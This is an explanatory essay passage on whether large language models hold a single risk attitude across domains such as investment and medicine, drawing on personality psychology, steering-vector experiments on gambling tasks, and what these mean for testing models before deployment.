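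### Stable patterns across different situations

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that broad traits predict behaviour poorly. The correlation between people's behaviour in two different situations, or between their questionnaire answers and their behaviour, seldom exceeded about 0.3. He concluded that psychologists had given too much weight to general traits and too little to the situation.

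Defenders of traits, notably Seymour Epstein, replied that behaviour in a single situation is a poor sample. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at 0.2, averages over two separate sets of 16 situations correlate at 0.8. A broad trait can therefore predict how someone behaves on average while hardly predicting what they will do in a particular situation. A hospital that uses a model for one kind of decision would need to predict how the model behaves in that particular situation.

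Mischel and Yuichi Shoda gave a different answer in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995). One child may become aggressive when other children tease them but not when an adult scolds them, while another child, equally aggressive on average, does the opposite. Mischel and Shoda argue that if each child keeps repeating the same pattern, then "if this situation, then that behaviour" is itself a disposition and part of the child's personality.

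Four invented models illustrate what this means for correlations.

| Invented model | Investment | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Cautious | Cautious |
| B | Cautious | Bold |
| C | Bold | Cautious |
| D | Bold | Bold |

The correlation between the two domains is zero. But if every model repeats its pattern whenever researchers test it, all four are entirely predictable. A low correlation therefore shows that a test in one domain can't reveal a model's character, though that character may still be stable.

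To detect such patterns, researchers need two separate sets of tasks in each domain. For each set they can remove the model's general level of caution and the domain's:

profile score = score − model's average − domain's average + overall average

Suppose model B scores 70 for caution in investment and 40 in medicine, and both domains average 50 across models. B's average is 55, so its profile scores are 70 − 55 − 50 + 50 = 15 in investment and −15 in medicine. If the second set of tasks gives similar numbers, the pattern is stable. If it gives numbers near zero, the first result was probably noise or a peculiarity of the first set.

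Claude Opus 5's caution depends on the scenario and might be a pattern of this kind. Mikaelson and colleagues read models' explanations for cautious choices and often found three considerations: effects that the stated numbers leave out, a gap between the amount of a good and its value, and legal or moral duties. Each could be the "if" in a stable rule, but these considerations weren't enough to predict which choices would be cautious. The battery also has only one vignette for each subject, so it can't show whether Opus 5 would repeat its pattern in new scenarios about the same subjects.

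### Evidence from inside a model

The most direct way to test for a single cause would be to find internal activity that tracks a model's caution in investment, then strengthen or weaken that activity while the model triages patients. If the two share a cause, strengthening the activity should make triage more cautious and weakening it should make triage bolder, while random changes of the same size should do neither. Published experiments on risk have come closer to this test with gambling tasks than with decisions as different as investment and triage.

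Even if researchers find the internal activity, the model may not use it. How much risk people take when gambling depends partly on whether their earlier gains and losses are settled or still open. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) could read this distinction from the internal state of Google's Gemma 3 4B, even for new prompts. The signal also seemed to predict the model's bets, which rose by 84 Swiss francs for each standard deviation increase in the signal. After the researchers controlled for features of the prompts, such as topic and amount, the increase fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant.

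Walsh and Barkett then added the signal to the model's internal state or subtracted it. The median change in the bets was zero at every strength they tested. A closely related version of the signal also barely affected whether the model classified prompts as settled or open, so the intervention may have been too weak to rule out that the model uses this information.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, found a clearer difference between predicting a model's bets and changing them. They studied Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in gambling games. Adding the internal direction that best predicted how aggressively a model bet had no effect on its bets. They built another direction by comparing the model's internal state in its boldest and most cautious rounds, controlling for its remaining money and the number of rounds played. Adding this second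 direction increased the share of its money that the model bet, and removing it lowered the share by 0.037 in Gemma and 0.052 in Llama.

Lee and colleagues also tested transfer between three games on Gemma: a slot machine, a choice among losing investments, and a wheel with hidden odds. Of the ten combinations of direction and game they planned, seven had the predicted effect, one short of the threshold they had set in advance. But three of the ten tested a direction in the game it came from, and three used a direction shared by all the games. Only four applied a direction from one game to another, and three of those had the predicted effect.

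All three failures occurred on the wheel, including one that used the wheel's own direction. Gemma already chose to spin it in 82% of rounds, which left little room for an increase, so the failures provide little evidence about transfer. The successes also provide limited evidence, because all three games involve gambling for money.

These results seem to support a shared cause more than those of Kocielnik and colleagues, whose vectors kept only 7% of their effect in a second game. But Lee and colleagues counted how many combinations moved as predicted, while Kocielnik and colleagues measured how much of the effect remained. A small but reliable effect could succeed on the first measure and nearly fail on the second. The studies also used different games, and Kocielnik and colleagues didn't test Gemma.

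*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) reports the widest test of transfer, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. The model chose between two gambles with different chances of paying $0, $50 and $100. The chosen gamble stayed, a random new one replaced the other, and the model chose again, 3,000 times in all. The researchers inferred the model's preferences from the gambles it kept most often. They then found the internal activity that predicted these preferences and turned it into a steering vector.

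The vector changed the model's choices in four other money gambles, such as a choice between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. It also changed how risky the model rated 150 activities, including cheating on an exam, heavy drinking and bungee jumping. Steering towards risk made the model's comments on such activities more lenient.

This effect extends well beyond money, but it concerns ratings and comments rather than choices. A rating of danger measures perceived risk, which can change without a change in attitude toward risk. The researchers also computed a separate vector for each layer, or stage of the model's processing. Steering worked best at layer 39 for choices and at layer 8 for ratings, so the strongest effects came from two different vectors. Applying one vector at one layer to choices about both money and health would better test whether the effects have a single cause.

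The vector also depended on how Zhu and colleagues measured the preferences. They built a second vector from the certainty equivalents the model stated for the same gambles. The two vectors were almost uncorrelated at layer 10 (0.04), and their correlation was still only 0.64 at layer 41.

Even if altering one thing changed choices in both domains, that thing might not be a risk attitude. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the vectors from instructions and the vectors from a model's own choices had little in common, yet seemed to depend on some of the same later processing. When they erased the instruction directions from the model's internal state throughout its computation, the vectors from its own choices lost 60% of their effect on play. On the questionnaires, steering almost stopped working when they removed directions for features such as quantities and answer formats. The shared processing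 may therefore be the process of producing a numerical answer. Every task that requires a number would depend on that process, whatever the model's attitude to risk.

A correlation across domains could also come from a temporary state. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), prompts that induced fear often made models extremely risk-averse, and in some settings Qwen3 8B almost never gambled. Altering a representation of fear might make a model more cautious in both financial and medical decisions. That wouldn't show that the model is usually afraid, or that differences in fear explain why some models are more cautious than others.

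### From the test to deployment

A trait with a single internal cause could still have little influence in deployment, where a model has different instructions, tools and options. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B played a slot machine that loses money on average. It went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose its stake once and kept it, and in 85% when it could choose a new stake after every round, under the same limit. A test with a single bet would have missed most of this risk, so a test for deployment needs to give the model the same options it will have there.

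A description of a model's choices can be useful even if nobody knows what inside the model causes them. Yamin and colleagues used each model's diagnoses to infer how heavily it weighed missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals. They then used these weights to predict how much the model's decisions would improve when a prompt specified different weights. The correlation between the predicted and actual improvements was 0.56.

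Predictions failed when the researchers instead gave the models accurate probabilities of illness. The correlation was −0.26, because the probabilities also changed how the models weighed the different errors. A hospital that adds a risk calculator to its system could therefore unintentionally change how cautious its model is, and should repeat its tests afterwards. Yamin and colleagues studied only medical decisions, so their method would still need to be tested by inferring the weights in one domain and using them to predict decisions in another.

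### Whether one attitude everywhere is desirable

If a model has the same risk attitude in every domain, people can learn that attitude from a few tests and rely on it in situations that nobody thought to test. Developers could also correct excessive caution once instead of separately in each domain. But a mistake in the shared attitude would affect every domain.

The same attitude can also be a poor fit for some tasks. Mikaelson and colleagues give the example of a choice between a sure 4 units and an even chance of 10 or nothing. If the units are dollars, the gamble is reasonable because it is worth 5 on average. But if they are units of medicine and a patient needs 4 to survive, the gamble risks the patient's life for 6 units they don't need. Mikaelson and colleagues worry that several leading models treat both cases as the same arithmetic problem and give little weight to legal or moral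 limits.

They suggest that users choose a model whose risk attitude hardly changes across domains if they want predictability, or one whose attitude changes a lot if they want flexibility. They also guess that a flexible model may need less further training to adopt a particular attitude, but they haven't tested this.

A model can be both predictable and flexible if it follows one rule that leads to different choices in different situations. In the medical example, the rule might be to give the patient the best chance of survival. Researchers could test for this rule by raising the amount the patient needs from 4 units to 8. A model that follows it would switch to the gamble, since 4 units would no longer help. A model that always prefers certainty would still take the 4 units, and one that maximises the expected number of units would gamble in both cases.
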